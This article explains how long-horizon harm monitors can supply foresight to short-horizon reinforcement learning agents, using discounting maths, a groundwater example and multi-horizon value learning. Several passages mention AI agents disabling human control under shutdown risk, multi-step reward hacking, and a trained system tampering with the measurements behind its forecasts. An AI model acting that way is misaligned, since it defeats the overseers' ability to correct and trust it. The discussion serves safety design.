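# Long-horizon harm monitors for agents that choose actions over a short horizon

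## What a short action horizon leaves out

A long-horizon harm monitor forecasts or tracks slow damage for an AI agent that considers only the near future when choosing actions. One reason to build such a short-sighted agent is that it has little to gain from gathering power or resources for later use. But it also gives no weight to damage that builds up slowly and predictably, such as the draining of an aquifer. The monitor supplies the missing foresight from outside the part of the system that picks actions. This is hard to do without bringing back the incentives that the short horizon removed.

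### Rewards, horizons and values

Most work on this subject uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which a program learns how to act from numerical feedback. At each time step, the agent is in some state (for a water manager, the level of the aquifer), picks an action, and receives a reward, which is a single number. The state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A policy is the agent's rule for picking an action in each state. Designers want a policy that collects a lot of reward, and to make that goal precise, they have to decide how much later rewards count.

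The discount factor, γ, determines how much an agent values future rewards. It is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t. A reward of 1 that is ten steps away counts as about 0.11 at γ = 0.8 and about 0.90 at γ = 0.99. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and researchers call such an agent myopic.

A discount factor γ can be converted into a length of time. After discounting, a reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 1/(1−γ), the same total an agent would get from 1/(1−γ) steps at full value and nothing afterwards. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this quantity the effective horizon. It is 5 steps at γ = 0.8 and 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The cut-off is gradual, so a reward that arrives at the effective horizon still keeps about a third of its weight.

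Many reinforcement learning algorithms work by forecasting these discounted sums. The value function V(s) is the expected total from state s onward, if the agent follows a given policy:

V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + … ]

The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the same total when the first action is a and the policy takes over from the second step. An agent that has the Q-values of the best possible policy needs no further planning, since it can pick the action with the highest Q-value. Both quantities depend on an assumption about later behaviour. Anyone forecasting the damage from pumping hard today must therefore specify what the agent does from tomorrow on.

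Raising the discount factor γ can make an action the best choice, and raising it further can reverse that. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fork in the road where the right-hand branch yields rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. The branch's discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0, 12.5 at γ = 0.5, 4.5 at γ = 0.9 and zero again at γ = 1. The best policy takes this branch only for middling values of γ, because the gain hardly counts when γ is low and the loss cancels it when γ is high. A designer who slightly lengthens a very short horizon may therefore make the agent more inclined to take actions that bring a gain now and a loss later.

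In language models, the horizon often depends on the length of the episode rather than on γ. Traditional training on human preferences treats a whole response as one action and ends the episode there, as *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) explains, while agent training adds up discounted reward over many steps. When each token (a word or piece of a word) counts as an action, developers commonly set γ to 1, which removes discounting, because the episodes are finite anyway, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026).

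### Why designers shorten the horizon, and what it costs

The main reason to give an agent a short action horizon is to remove the reward for long schemes. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes an agent that plans only N steps ahead, so it never works on new capabilities that would benefit it only after those steps, and its overseers can more easily foresee what its actions will lead to. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) sets the discount factor γ to 0 to stop training from teaching multi-step reward hacks, which are plans that score well but that the designers would reject if they understood them. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) calculates that a misaligned agent with γ near 0.99 has a strong incentive to disable human control when it faces even a 1% chance of shutdown per step.

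Another reason to plan over a short horizon is accuracy. When an agent plans with a learned model of the world, the model's errors compound over a long plan, so the agent can do better by planning with a lower γ than the one its designers judge it by. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calculates a bound on the loss for random ten-state problems judged at γ = 0.99. When the model was learned from fewer than 50,000 samples, the bound was lowest if the agent planned at γ = 0. It was lowest at γ = 0.99 only with more than 900,000 samples. The bound multiplies the term for model error by 1/(1−γ)², which is 25 at γ = 0.8 and 10,000 at γ = 0.99. Actual losses may be well below this theoretical bound, but a separate component that does the long-range forecasting has the same problem with compounding errors.

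*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent on it. It also discusses myopic reinforcement learning as an alternative, and openly acknowledges the drawbacks of short horizons. A myopic agent maximises only the reward of the present step, which the user supplies by judging individual actions. A person can teach a backflip this way without being able to do one. Such an agent may also be less likely to resist being switched off or to disable its monitoring, since that misbehaviour can take several steps to increase its reward.

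The problem is credit assignment, or working out which present action deserves credit or blame for a later outcome. The agent does this in ordinary reinforcement learning, but the user has to do it when training is myopic. Leike and colleagues concede that this limits the agent's ingenuity and leaves the user "responsible for avoiding long-term negative consequences". They think it may be good enough for tasks where people find credit assignment reasonably easy.

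Slow damage is not one of those tasks. Elsewhere in the same paper, Leike and colleagues list delayed effects among the things that make outcomes hard for people to evaluate unaided, giving the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem. So the short horizon leaves users responsible for the consequences they are worst at judging. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues that the immediate ratings on which developers largely train current chatbots often fail to capture long-term harm to people's cognitive capacity, relationships, emotional well-being and sense of agency.

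### A worked example: groundwater

Suppose an agent runs the pumps on a coastal aquifer. The aquifer holds 1,000 units of water, and rain adds 5 units a day. Low pumping takes 5 units a day and earns a reward of 2, while high pumping takes 15 units and earns 3. If the aquifer falls to 400 units, salt water enters and does irreversible damage worth 100, and after that only low pumping is possible.

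High pumping lowers the stock by 10 units a day, so it uses up the 600 spare units in 60 days. Compare a policy of pumping high for as long as possible with a policy of pumping low throughout. The high policy earns 1 more per day for 60 days and then incurs the damage. From then on both policies earn 2 a day, so nothing further separates them. What matters is therefore the size of two discounted sums:

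extra income = 1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^59 = (1 − γ^60)/(1 − γ)

damage = 100 × γ^60

At γ = 0.8 the extra income is worth about 5 and the damage about 0.00015, so the agent pumps high. At γ = 0.99 the income is worth 45.3 and the damage 54.7, so it pumps low. The agent switches from high to low pumping just below γ = 0.985, where the effective horizon is about 65 days, slightly longer than the salt takes to arrive.

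The short-sighted agent would change its choice only if the penalty for the damage were very large. At γ = 0.8, the designer would need to set the penalty for the salt above 3.2 million to outweigh extra income worth 5. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* presents this insensitivity to the far future as an advantage. If the reward function is wrong about events that can only happen in the far future, the error has no immediate safety implications for an agent with a short horizon. That is true, but a correct penalty for salt in the aquifer also has practically no effect on this agent.

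The calculation assumes that the agent picks one pumping rate and keeps it. (Saklakov similarly compares two fixed policies, immediate takeover and permanent cooperation.) This simplification matters because an agent that could reset the pumps every morning, and that knew exactly where the danger line was, would do better than it would with either fixed rate. It would pump high for 59 days and drop to low with 410 units left. It would make that switch even at γ = 0.8, because by then the damage would be one day away and would count for 80.

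This last-minute stop depends on the damage following at once. Suppose the salt reached the wells two weeks after the pumping that let it in, and high pumping could continue in the meantime. At the brink, the agent with γ = 0.8 would weigh about 4.8 of extra income against 4.4 of damage and keep pumping, while the agent with γ = 0.99 would weigh 13 of extra income against 87 of damage and stop. A fully myopic agent, with γ = 0, would pump past the line with or without the delay. Real aquifers, fisheries and soils tend to have lags and uncertain thresholds, so the simple version with a standing choice is a reasonable model of the harder problem.

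### Separating the choice of action from the forecast of harm

The designer wanted to avoid raising γ, the obvious remedy, but can instead split the job between two components. A short-horizon selector picks the actions, using only rewards within a few steps. A second component picks no actions and produces a harm estimate, which is a forecast of long-run damage. In the groundwater case, the selector would still compare 3 with 2, while the second component would forecast that the salt arrives on day 60 at the present rate. That forecast could then be used to block high pumping, lower its score, or warn a person.

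People suggested versions of this idea informally before anyone worked out the details. Participants in online discussions of AI safety proposed pairing a myopic AI, which acts, with a separate AI that works only on long-term problems. In the 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith approached the idea through human oversight. People who give an AI a short task still care whether the drinking water is poisoned in a century, and Carlsmith suggests that they might prevent such outcomes "by other means", for example by reasoning for themselves about the effects of what the AI does or proposes. Carlsmith also observes that keeping next year's water unpoisoned is a much broader target than making a company a billion dollars. If that is right, estimating harm is easier than long-range planning, since it only requires ruling out some bad futures, not finding the way to a particular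 good one. But Carlsmith worries that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term agent into a dangerous long-term optimiser, and adding a forecasting module to the agent is one conceivable way to do so.

The harm estimate can take three forms. The first is a set of value estimates for the same harm at many discount factors, so that the salt barely affects the estimate at γ = 0.8 but clearly affects it at γ = 0.99. The second is a predictor of a chosen indicator, such as the water drawn over the next hundred days or the chance that the aquifer becomes unusable. The third is a forecast made outside the agent. For example, a hydrologist or a program can take a measured fall from 1,000 to 900 in ten days and extrapolate it to 400 without knowing how the agent works.

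Two tests apply to each of these designs. The first is whether the combined system recovers the foresight, so that it pumps low or stops in time where the selector alone would have gone on. The second is whether it does so without restoring the incentives that the short horizon was meant to remove.

A short horizon does not guarantee that the selector passes the second test. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers a recommender system that chooses, one item at a time, whatever has the highest predicted effect on a long-term measure such as user retention. The system looks myopic because each choice is greedy, but the prediction serves as a Q-value. If the operator keeps deploying the system and retraining the predictor on the results, each round improves the policy a little, and under mild assumptions the process converges on the same behaviour as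 ordinary long-horizon reinforcement learning. Similarly, a pump controller that maximised today's income plus an accurate forecast of all later reward at γ = 0.99 would be equivalent to the agent with γ = 0.99.

A design that passes both tests must therefore differ from that controller in what the forecast covers (harm alone, or everything the agent might earn), the future behaviour it assumes, the data behind it, or how it affects the choice of action. Farquhar and colleagues, for instance, include an overseer's judgement of an action's future usefulness in the reward but exclude the action's observed consequences.

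The forecaster's own training can also give it bad incentives. In *Recursive forecasting*, a 2026 post from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Arun points out that a model rewarded in training only soon after each answer may give distant forecasts that look impressive but are inaccurate. The proposed fix is a chain of short forecasts. In August the model predicts its September forecast, in September it predicts its October forecast, and so on. Each forecast is graded against the next, and the last is graded against the event itself. But Arun expects such forecasts to become much less reliable when developers train another system to score well on them, partly because that system could learn to tamper with the measurements behind the final grade. A harm estimate that predicts the date of the salt correctly when nobody acts on it may go wrong once the pump controller's training rewards low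 estimates.

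## Estimating the same harm over many time horizons

The most direct way to estimate harm is to learn a value function that adds up harm instead of reward. Researchers call the signal that a value function adds up its cumulant. For the aquifer, the cumulant is 100 on the day the salt enters and 0 on every other day. Estimating this harm at several discount factors shows how much of it falls beyond the selector's horizon, and roughly when it will occur.

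### Learning many estimates from one stream of experience

Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, corrects a value estimate after every step. Suppose the agent pumps high for a day and the aquifer goes from state s to state s′. For each discount factor γ, the learner then does the following:

1. It records the harm c that occurred that day, which is usually 0.
2. It looks up its present estimate for the new state, V(s′), and calculates a target, c + γV(s′).
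3. It subtracts the old estimate to get the TD error, δ = c + γV(s′) − V(s).
4. It moves the old estimate part of the way to the target: V(s) ← V(s) + αδ, where the learning rate α is between 0 and 1.

The target uses the estimate V(s′) in place of the harm that will actually follow. Correcting one estimate with another is called bootstrapping. Without it, the learner would have to wait 60 days for the salt before it could correct its forecast from day 0.

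Suppose every estimate starts at 0 and α = 1. The first time the aquifer falls to 400 units, the estimate for that state jumps to 100. On the next run, the estimate for 410 units becomes 99 at γ = 0.99 and 80 at γ = 0.8. On the run after that, the estimate for 420 units becomes 98 and 64. Each run extends the nonzero estimates back by one day, so they reach the full aquifer on run 61. Using several days of real outcomes before bootstrapping can speed this up. But the training data must include the salt at least once, either from a simulator or from records of other aquifers, because otherwise every estimate stays at 0.

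The estimates differ only in γ, so adding horizons takes more memory and arithmetic but no extra experience. They must all assume the same future behaviour, or reference policy. In *Time Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Reinke (2020) trains many estimates on one stream of experience with Q-learning, which replaces V(s′) in the target with the value of the best next action. Q-learning is off-policy, so it can learn about one policy from actions that another policy chose. In a grid world with seven possible goals, Reinke's agent adapted immediately each time the objective changed, while ordinary Q-learning needed about 3,000 episodes per objective.

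Reinke wanted a library of different behaviours, so having a separate best policy for each discount factor was useful. In a harm monitor this would be a fault, because two estimates would differ in policy as well as horizon. The choice of reference policy also matters. If the estimates assumed the least harmful behaviour from tomorrow on, they would put the harm of pumping high today at 0 until the stock fell to 410 units, because until then the agent could still switch to low pumping in time. The figures below assume that high pumping continues.

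### Measuring what the short horizon misses

The difference between a long-horizon and a short-horizon estimate of the same harm is the part that the short horizon misses. Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, developed a method called TD(Δ) that learns such differences directly. It uses a series of increasing discount factors γ₀, γ₁, γ₂ and so on, and defines

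W_z = V_γz − V_γ(z−1), with W₀ = V_γ0

The estimate at any discount factor in the series is then the sum of the W terms up to that point. To get a learning rule for W_z, write each of the two values as today's signal plus the discounted value of the next state, and subtract one from the other. Today's signal cancels, which leaves

W_z(s_t) = E[ (γ_z − γ_(z−1)) V_γ(z−1)(s_(t+1)) + γ_z W_z(s_(t+1)) ]

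This equation has the same form as the one for an ordinary value function, except that the shorter-horizon estimate replaces the reward, so TD learning can train each W_z in the usual way. Romoff and colleagues double the effective horizon from one discount factor to the next, so eight estimates cover horizons from 1 to 128 steps.

For the aquifer under continued high pumping, with just two discount factors, the estimates are:

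| Days until the salt | V at γ = 0.8 | V at γ = 0.99 | Difference (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.00015 | 54.7 | 54.7 |
| 15 | 3.5 | 86.0 | 82.5 |
| 1 | 80 | 99 | 19 |

Sixty days before the salt arrives, almost all of the harm falls outside the selector's horizon. W, the difference between the long-horizon and short-horizon estimates, peaks about two weeks before the salt arrives and then shrinks because the short-horizon estimate starts to include the harm too. A falling W therefore doesn't indicate safety, and anyone using it as a warning also needs to watch the long-horizon estimate.

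Romoff and colleagues designed TD(Δ) to speed up long-horizon learning, and most of their experiments test that. In a ring of five states, with effective horizons from 4 to 250 steps, TD(Δ) was about as accurate as a single long-horizon estimator or significantly more accurate. They also added it to PPO, a widely used training algorithm, on nine hard Atari games. The average score on Hero rose from 21,038 to 29,074, but the score on Zaxxon fell from 7,366 to 396, or to 3,291 with different settings. Hero gave about 13 rewards per 100 steps, while Zaxxon gave only about 1. Lengthening the shortest horizon brought the Zaxxon score back to the level of ordinary PPO. Still, the worse result with rarer rewards is discouraging for harm monitors, since slow damage tends to give an even rarer signal than Zaxxon's rewards.

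Plots of the separate W terms during an episode are more encouraging. The longest-range term declined early and steadily before a lost life, while the shortest-range term followed immediate events, which is how a harm monitor should behave. But the plots cover only one episode in each of two games, and the agent had already lost many lives in training, whereas the managers of a real aquifer may see the salt only once.

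### One network for every horizon

Separate estimates cover only the horizons that the designer picked. *Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2020) instead feeds the discount factor γ into the network alongside the state, so a user can ask for a forecast at any horizon within the trained range. At each step, the learner draws several discount factors, calculates a TD error for each from the same experience, and adds up the corrections. If it drew γ uniformly between 0 and 1, half the draws would have effective horizons under 2 steps and only 1 in 100 would exceed 100 steps. Sherstan and colleagues therefore recommend drawing some values uniformly in γ and others uniformly in the effective horizon.

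The method also works for signals other than reward. In one test, a person steered a robot arm around a wire maze with a joystick for about 12 minutes while the network forecast the speed of the shoulder joint. The network's total error was lower than that of a single-horizon predictor at γ = 0.9 (1,025 against 1,124) and γ = 0.983 (379 against 440), but slightly higher at γ = 0.99 (273 against 253). On the Atari game Centipede, interpolating between several fixed-horizon networks gave better forecasts than the single flexible network. A harm monitor that needs only a few long horizons would probably do better with fixed-horizon networks.

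Sherstan and colleagues noticed that a network could achieve the lowest average error by always predicting the average outcome, so they also required forecasts to correlate with what happened. Harm monitors need the same check because a forecast of almost no harm is nearly right almost every day.

### Building other discount curves

Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning Over Multiple Horizons*, combine many exponential estimates into a value with a differently shaped discount curve. Their main example is hyperbolic discounting, which multiplies a reward t steps away by 1/(1 + kt). This weight falls quickly at first and slowly later on. With k = 1, it equals the average of γ^t over all discount factors from 0 to 1:

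∫₀¹ γ^t dγ = 1/(1 + t)

A value is a weighted sum of future rewards, so averaging exponential discounts to get a hyperbolic one means the hyperbolic value is the same average of the exponential values. A finite set of exponential estimates can approximate that average, and weighting them differently produces other discount curves. With k = 1, salt 60 days away counts for 100/61, or about 1.6, roughly 10,000 times as much as at γ = 0.8.

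This curve can be derived from the risk of dying before collecting a reward. If that risk is known and constant, γ can stand for the chance of surviving each step, and exponential discounting is right. If the risk is constant but unknown, and higher risks are exponentially less likely, averaging over the possible risks gives the hyperbolic curve. Fedus and colleagues tested this in Pathworld, where an agent chooses between paths, and longer paths offer larger rewards but a higher risk of dying. The hyperbolic estimates had a mean squared error of 0.002, against at least 0.566 for any single discount factor they tried. The error rose to 0.814 when the assumed k was half the true value, and to 0.493 when it was double. Much of the benefit therefore depends on knowing how risky the environment is.

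The agent also beat Rainbow, a strong Atari agent, in 14 of 19 games. But a control agent that learned the same set of estimates and chose its actions with an ordinary exponentially discounted estimate did about as well. Fedus and colleagues conclude that the gain came from learning over many horizons as a side task, which improved the network's internal representation of the game.

This result matters when the long-horizon estimates are meant only for monitoring. If they share a network with the selector, training them can change the selector's behaviour even when their outputs are not used to choose actions. A better representation does not by itself give the selector long-term aims. But to rule out any influence from this training, a designer would have to put the harm estimates in a separate network or stop their corrections from reaching the shared layers.

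### Working out when the harm will arrive

A single discounted value combines the size of a harm with its date, so a reader can't tell them apart. At γ = 0.99 per day, a value of 54.7 could mean a harm of 100 in 60 days or a harm of 54.7 today. Tiganj, Gershman and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating scale-invariant future in continuous time*, give the example of a very hot cup of coffee. A single value for the coffee would hide the fact that it burns the mouth now but will be delicious in a few minutes.

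Two estimates are enough to find both the size and the date of a single harm. A harm of size H on day T has the value Hγ^T, so taking the ratio of two estimates removes H:

V₁/V₂ = (γ₁/γ₂)^T, and so T = ln(V₁/V₂) / ln(γ₁/γ₂)

For the full aquifer, V is 54.7 at γ = 0.99 and 29.8 at γ = 0.98. The formula gives ln(54.7/29.8) / ln(0.99/0.98), which is about 60 days. Dividing 54.7 by 0.99^60 then gives the size, 100.

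The general method is an inverse Laplace transform. If γ is written as e^(−s), a value becomes the sum of each day's expected harm multiplied by e^(−st), where t is the number of days until that day. The values at all rates s form the Laplace transform of the schedule of future harm, and inverting the transform recovers the schedule. Tiganj and colleagues describe a neural network that works on this principle. Units in one layer hold memories that fade at different rates, which gives the Laplace transform of the recent past. A second layer compares neighbouring units to approximate the inverse, producing a timeline of what happened when. The network associates this timeline with the present event, so it can later predict what will follow a similar event and when. The timing error grows in proportion to the delay, so it is about ten times larger for an event 60 days away than for one 6 days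 away.

Inversion also magnifies errors in the estimates. In the aquifer example, a 5% error in one of the two values moves the date by about 5 days. Discount factors that are further apart reduce this effect if the percentage error stays the same. With γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, a 5% error moves the date by only about 1 day. But the value at γ = 0.95 is just 4.6, and a learner may not estimate such a small value to within 5%. An error of 1.5 in that value, which is 5% of 29.8, would move the date by 7 to 10 days.

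The problem is much harder when there are several harms at different dates. Suppose there will be a harm of 50 on day 30 and another of 50 on day 90. The two-estimate formula gives a single harm of 92 on day 47, when nothing happens. More estimates can separate the two harms in principle, but only if they are extremely accurate. For example, replacing the harm of 100 on day 60 with harms of 50 on days 50 and 70 changes the value at γ = 0.99 by only 0.5% and the value at γ = 0.98 by 2%, so estimates with 5% errors cannot distinguish the two cases. Values also average over possible outcomes, so a 50% risk of salt looks the same as a certain harm of half the size. A set of estimates is therefore better for showing that harm is weeks away, not days, than for dating each harm.

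### Why long-horizon estimates are less accurate

The estimates with γ close to 1 carry most of the information about distant harm, but they are the hardest to learn, partly because small errors add up over the horizon. If a faulty sensor overstates each day's harm by 0.1, it adds 0.1/(1−γ) to the estimate, which is 0.5 at γ = 0.8 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

Random noise adds up in a similar way. Romoff and colleagues use a bound that Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh derived in 2000 for learning in rounds, where each round draws fresh samples from every state. With high probability, the largest error after a round is at most

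ε(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ) + γ^k × (the error after the previous round)

Here k is the number of real steps before bootstrapping, and ε is a sampling error that shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Over many rounds the bound settles at ε/(1−γ), which is 5ε at γ = 0.8 and 100ε at γ = 0.99. Reducing the bound at γ = 0.99 to 5ε would take about 400 times as many samples. For a steady reward, the value also grows in proportion to 1/(1−γ), which makes the larger error easier to tolerate. But a single harm of 100 adds at most 100 to the value, however close γ is to 1, so the error grows relative to the value.

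Learning is also slower over longer horizons. With k = 1, cutting an initial error to a tenth takes 11 rounds at γ = 0.8 and about 230 at γ = 0.99, even without noise. TD(Δ) uses a small k for the short-horizon terms and a large k for the long-horizon terms. This reduces the variance, but errors in the short-horizon estimates then bias the longer ones.

Animal brains may also make predictions over several horizons. Mohebi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Dopamine transients follow a striatal gradient of reward time horizons*, trained rats to associate tones with food after 0.6, 3 or 12 seconds. Dopamine responses in the striatum, a region involved in movement and motivation, fell off fastest with delay in the dorsolateral part and slowest in the ventral part. *Topographic distinction in long-term value signals* describes one monkey dopamine neuron whose activity best fitted γ = 0.66 and another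 that best fitted γ = 0. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* reports that the dopamine circuit itself calculates something close to a TD error, with γ below 1. Mohebi and colleagues leave open how a brain decides which horizon to act on.

### Systems that use the long horizons to choose actions

Several 2026 systems learn estimates over many horizons and use the long-horizon ones to influence the agent's actions. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* trains Q-values at ten discount factors from 0.5 to 1, and a gating network sets their weights in each state. The gate learns from undiscounted reward, so the system is trained to maximise long-run total reward even when it relies on short-horizon estimates. Across three grid-world tasks in sequence, the agent scored between 36 and 40 points per episode, comparable to the best single discount factor for each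 task. In five of the ten runs on the last task, though, the gate gave more weight to discount factors that performed worse on their own.

In *Q(γ_H)*, Albelaihi and Altahhan (2026) use a fixed rule instead of a trained gate. The rule shifts weight to the long horizons when the Q-values clearly favour one action, and to the short ones when the actions look about equally good. On MountainCar, where the reward for good driving comes late, the agent needed 6.0% fewer steps over training than the best method with a fixed discount factor. On CliffWalking, where mistakes are heavily penalised, it needed more steps than ordinary Q-learning (58.3 against 55.2 per episode). The average discount factor in the MountainCar mix rose from 0.782 to 0.816 during training. An agent built this way becomes more far-sighted as it becomes more confident, which would work against a designer's attempt to make it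 safer by shortening its horizon.

Albelaihi and Altahhan also tracked the gap between the highest and lowest estimates for an action, as a possible sign of uncertainty. The gap grew during training, as the agent became more decisive. In a harm monitor, a wide gap between the estimates for different horizons may simply mean that the harm is far in the future, so the gap cannot also serve as a measure of how unreliable the forecast is.

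In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) build on *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) and identify a flaw in how the agent designed by Fedus and colleagues chooses actions. Under hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, delaying a reward from now to the next step halves its value, but delaying it from step 9 to step 10 reduces its value by only about a tenth. An agent that restarts the discount curve at every step always applies the steepest discounting to the next step, so it may abandon a patient plan that it preferred earlier. For example, a pump controller of this kind could plan to cut pumping next month, then put it off when next month comes. Moghimi and colleagues instead measure time from the start of the episode and give more weight to the long-horizon estimates as the episode goes on. With three runs per game, their agent beat, in 39 of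 50 Atari games, the version that restarts the curve, and the median improvement was 18%. Because the flaw is in how actions are chosen, it affects a set of harm estimates only when someone combines them into a score and acts on it.

A harm monitor can use the same learning rule as these systems, but it forecasts a different signal and sends the forecasts to a different place. The 2026 systems forecast reward and choose actions by comparing combinations of those forecasts. In a monitoring design, the long-horizon estimates would cover only harm and would go, for example, to a person or to a constraint with its own discount factor. Leaving income out of the long-horizon estimates is a safeguard, because if the designer also stored estimates of income at γ = 0.99, anyone could turn the pump controller into a long-horizon agent just by changing which estimate it maximises.

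## Predicting resource use with general value functions

In the groundwater example, the salt enters the aquifer once, on day 60, but the water level falls every day before that. TD learning works as well on the falling level as on the salt. A general value function (GVF) is a value function that adds up any measurable signal, not only reward, such as litres pumped or power used. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the examples of whether a loud bang just occurred and whether a tree is visible.

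### Turning a question into a forecast

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, introduced GVFs as a way for a robot to store knowledge as answers to precise questions. To pose a question, a designer chooses a cumulant (what to add up), a reference policy (how the agent will act in the meantime) and a discount factor for each state (when to stop counting). The GVF is then

V(s) = E[ c₀ + γ₁c₁ + γ₁γ₂c₂ + γ₁γ₂γ₃c₃ + … ]

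Here c₀ is today's cumulant, c₁ is tomorrow's, γ₁ is the discount factor for tomorrow's state, and so on. The expectation assumes the agent follows the reference policy. If γ is the same in every state, this is an ordinary value function with the cumulant in place of reward. Each γ multiplies all later terms, so a state with γ = 0 ends the forecast.

Several plain questions about the aquifer fit this form:

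| Question | Cumulant | Reference policy | Discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much water will be drawn before the next rainy season if pumping continues as now? | Units pumped that day | Today's pumping rate | 1 until the rainy season starts, then 0 |
| How many days are left before the stock falls to 400 units at the high rate? | 1 every day | High pumping | 1 while the stock is above 400, then 0 |
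| What is the chance of salt before the next inspection at the high rate? | 1 on the day salt first enters, otherwise 0 | High pumping | 1 until the inspection, then 0 |
| How far will the stock fall over roughly the next 100 days? | That day's fall in the stock | Today's pumping rate | 0.99 every day |

If the rainy season is 40 days away and the agent is pumping high, the answer to the first question is 600 units. The forecaster needs both the date and the water level as inputs, because the total depends on how many days are left. The forecast in the last question has no fixed end date. A constant γ can stand for the chance that the forecast continues at each step, so this forecast has a 1% chance of ending each day and lasts 100 days on average.

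A prediction with a sharp cut-off leaves out whatever comes after it. *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning* (Martha White, 2017) shows this with a simulated taxi that receives a small penalty for each turn, and twice as much with a passenger on board. When γ was 0 at pickup, the taxi learned the route to the passenger with the smallest penalty, but then had to make more turns on the way to the destination, for a total reward of −8. When γ was 0.1 at pickup, a little of the later penalty counted, and the taxi achieved the best possible total, −7.7. Similarly, a forecast of water drawn before the rainy season doesn't show that the aquifer may start the season one day away from turning salty.

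### Learning many forecasts from one stream of behaviour

In Sutton and colleagues' Horde architecture, many small learners called demons run in parallel on the same sensor data. Each demon learns one GVF, with its own cumulant, reference policy and discount factor. On a wheeled robot called the Critterbot, one demon learned to forecast how many time steps it would take the robot to hit a wall. Its cumulant was 1 on every step, its reference policy was to drive forward, and its discount factor dropped to 0 when the front sensor passed a threshold. The countdown to 400 units in the table is constructed the same way. Another demon forecast how long a spinning wheel would take to stop, and it adjusted when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet to mid-air and then to a wooden floor.

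The robot in the wall test alternated between driving forward, reversing and resting, while the forecast assumed that it would keep driving forward. The demon therefore had to learn off-policy. One common method multiplies each correction by the probability that the reference policy would take the action, divided by the probability that the actual policy would. Suppose the aquifer's manager tosses a coin each day to choose high or low pumping. For a forecast that assumes constant high pumping, this method doubles the corrections on high days and zeroes them on low days. The forecast can learn from short runs of high pumping, so nobody has to pump high for 60 days in a row to train it. It still needs some experience at every water level that it passes through, including levels near the danger line.

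In *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, White, Modayil and Sutton (2018) trained 795 such forecasts at once, one for each combination of 53 sensors, five constant actions such as driving forward or stopping, and three discount factors (0, 0.5 and 0.8). A laptop updated all of them in 45 milliseconds per step. After 7.3 hours of largely random driving, the forecasts were on average better than always guessing the mean. None of them diverged, although some had in earlier runs with larger learning rates.

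To check the forecasts, White and colleagues interrupted the robot about every five seconds and made it carry out a single action for five seconds. The same test on an aquifer would mean pumping at a high rate until salt entered it. Even on the robot, these tests limited how many policies and how long a timescale the researchers could study, so they developed a measure of learning progress that needs no tests. It estimates how much forecasts at successive steps disagree, counting only disagreement that the learner could remove with the inputs it has. They used it to track forecasts for a thousand policies.

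Horde can also learn to act, but a harm monitor should use it only for prediction. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (2025) describes the standard distinction between prediction, which means learning the value of a given policy, and control, which means learning a policy that maximises value. Some of Sutton and colleagues' demons learned control. One trained on 8.5 hours of random wandering to maximise the reading of a light sensor, and when the researchers gave it control, the robot typically turned and drove straight to the lamp. A demon that had learned to minimise salt damage at γ = 0.99 would likewise be a long-horizon agent that could act once someone connected it to the pumps, whereas a forecast for a fixed reference policy contains no plan for minimising the damage.

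### How far ahead the experiments looked

The largest early demonstration also used the Critterbot. Modayil, White and Sutton (2011), in *Multi-timescale Nexting in a Reinforcement Learning Robot*, borrowed the word "nexting" from psychology, where it refers to the constant small predictions that people and animals make about what will happen next. The robot circled a two-metre pen about once every 40 seconds and learned 2,160 forecasts at four timescales, from 0.1 to 8 seconds. Of these, 212 covered its 53 sensors and 1,948 covered 487 features computed from the sensor readings. Updating all the forecasts took 55 milliseconds, within the robot's 100-millisecond time step, and most of the learning was complete within 30 minutes.

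The forecasts for a light sensor rose before the robot reached a lamp and fell before it left. They were inaccurate for a while when the robot stopped beside the lamp to cool its motors, which it rarely did there. Modayil and colleagues also trained one forecast of resource use, which predicted the power that the motors would consume before the light sensor reached its maximum or about two seconds passed. That forecast's discount factor was normally 0.95 and dropped to 0.1 when the sensor was at its maximum.

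In *GVFs in the Real World*, Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a drinking-water treatment plant with 480 sensors, each read once a second. They dropped the sensors whose readings never changed, which left 185, and added the plant's operating mode and running averages of past readings to the network's inputs. They replayed recorded data in order, as if the plant were running live. In the first experiment, the network trained on four days of data and made predictions on the fifth with γ = 0.99, a horizon of about 100 seconds. A network that stopped learning after the fourth day still did well on the fifth.

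The second experiment left a longer gap between training and forecasting. The network trained on data from 1 to 23 November and made forecasts for the first week of December, with one reading every 10 seconds and a horizon of about 1,000 seconds. At first, its forecasts of incoming water temperature and filter pressure were far off. A copy that kept learning during that week corrected these errors, while the frozen copy could not adjust. Janjua and colleagues plot this result for the two sensors but give no overall figure for the improvement. A monitor for slow damage has to work for years while its surroundings change, so it would probably need to keep learning too.

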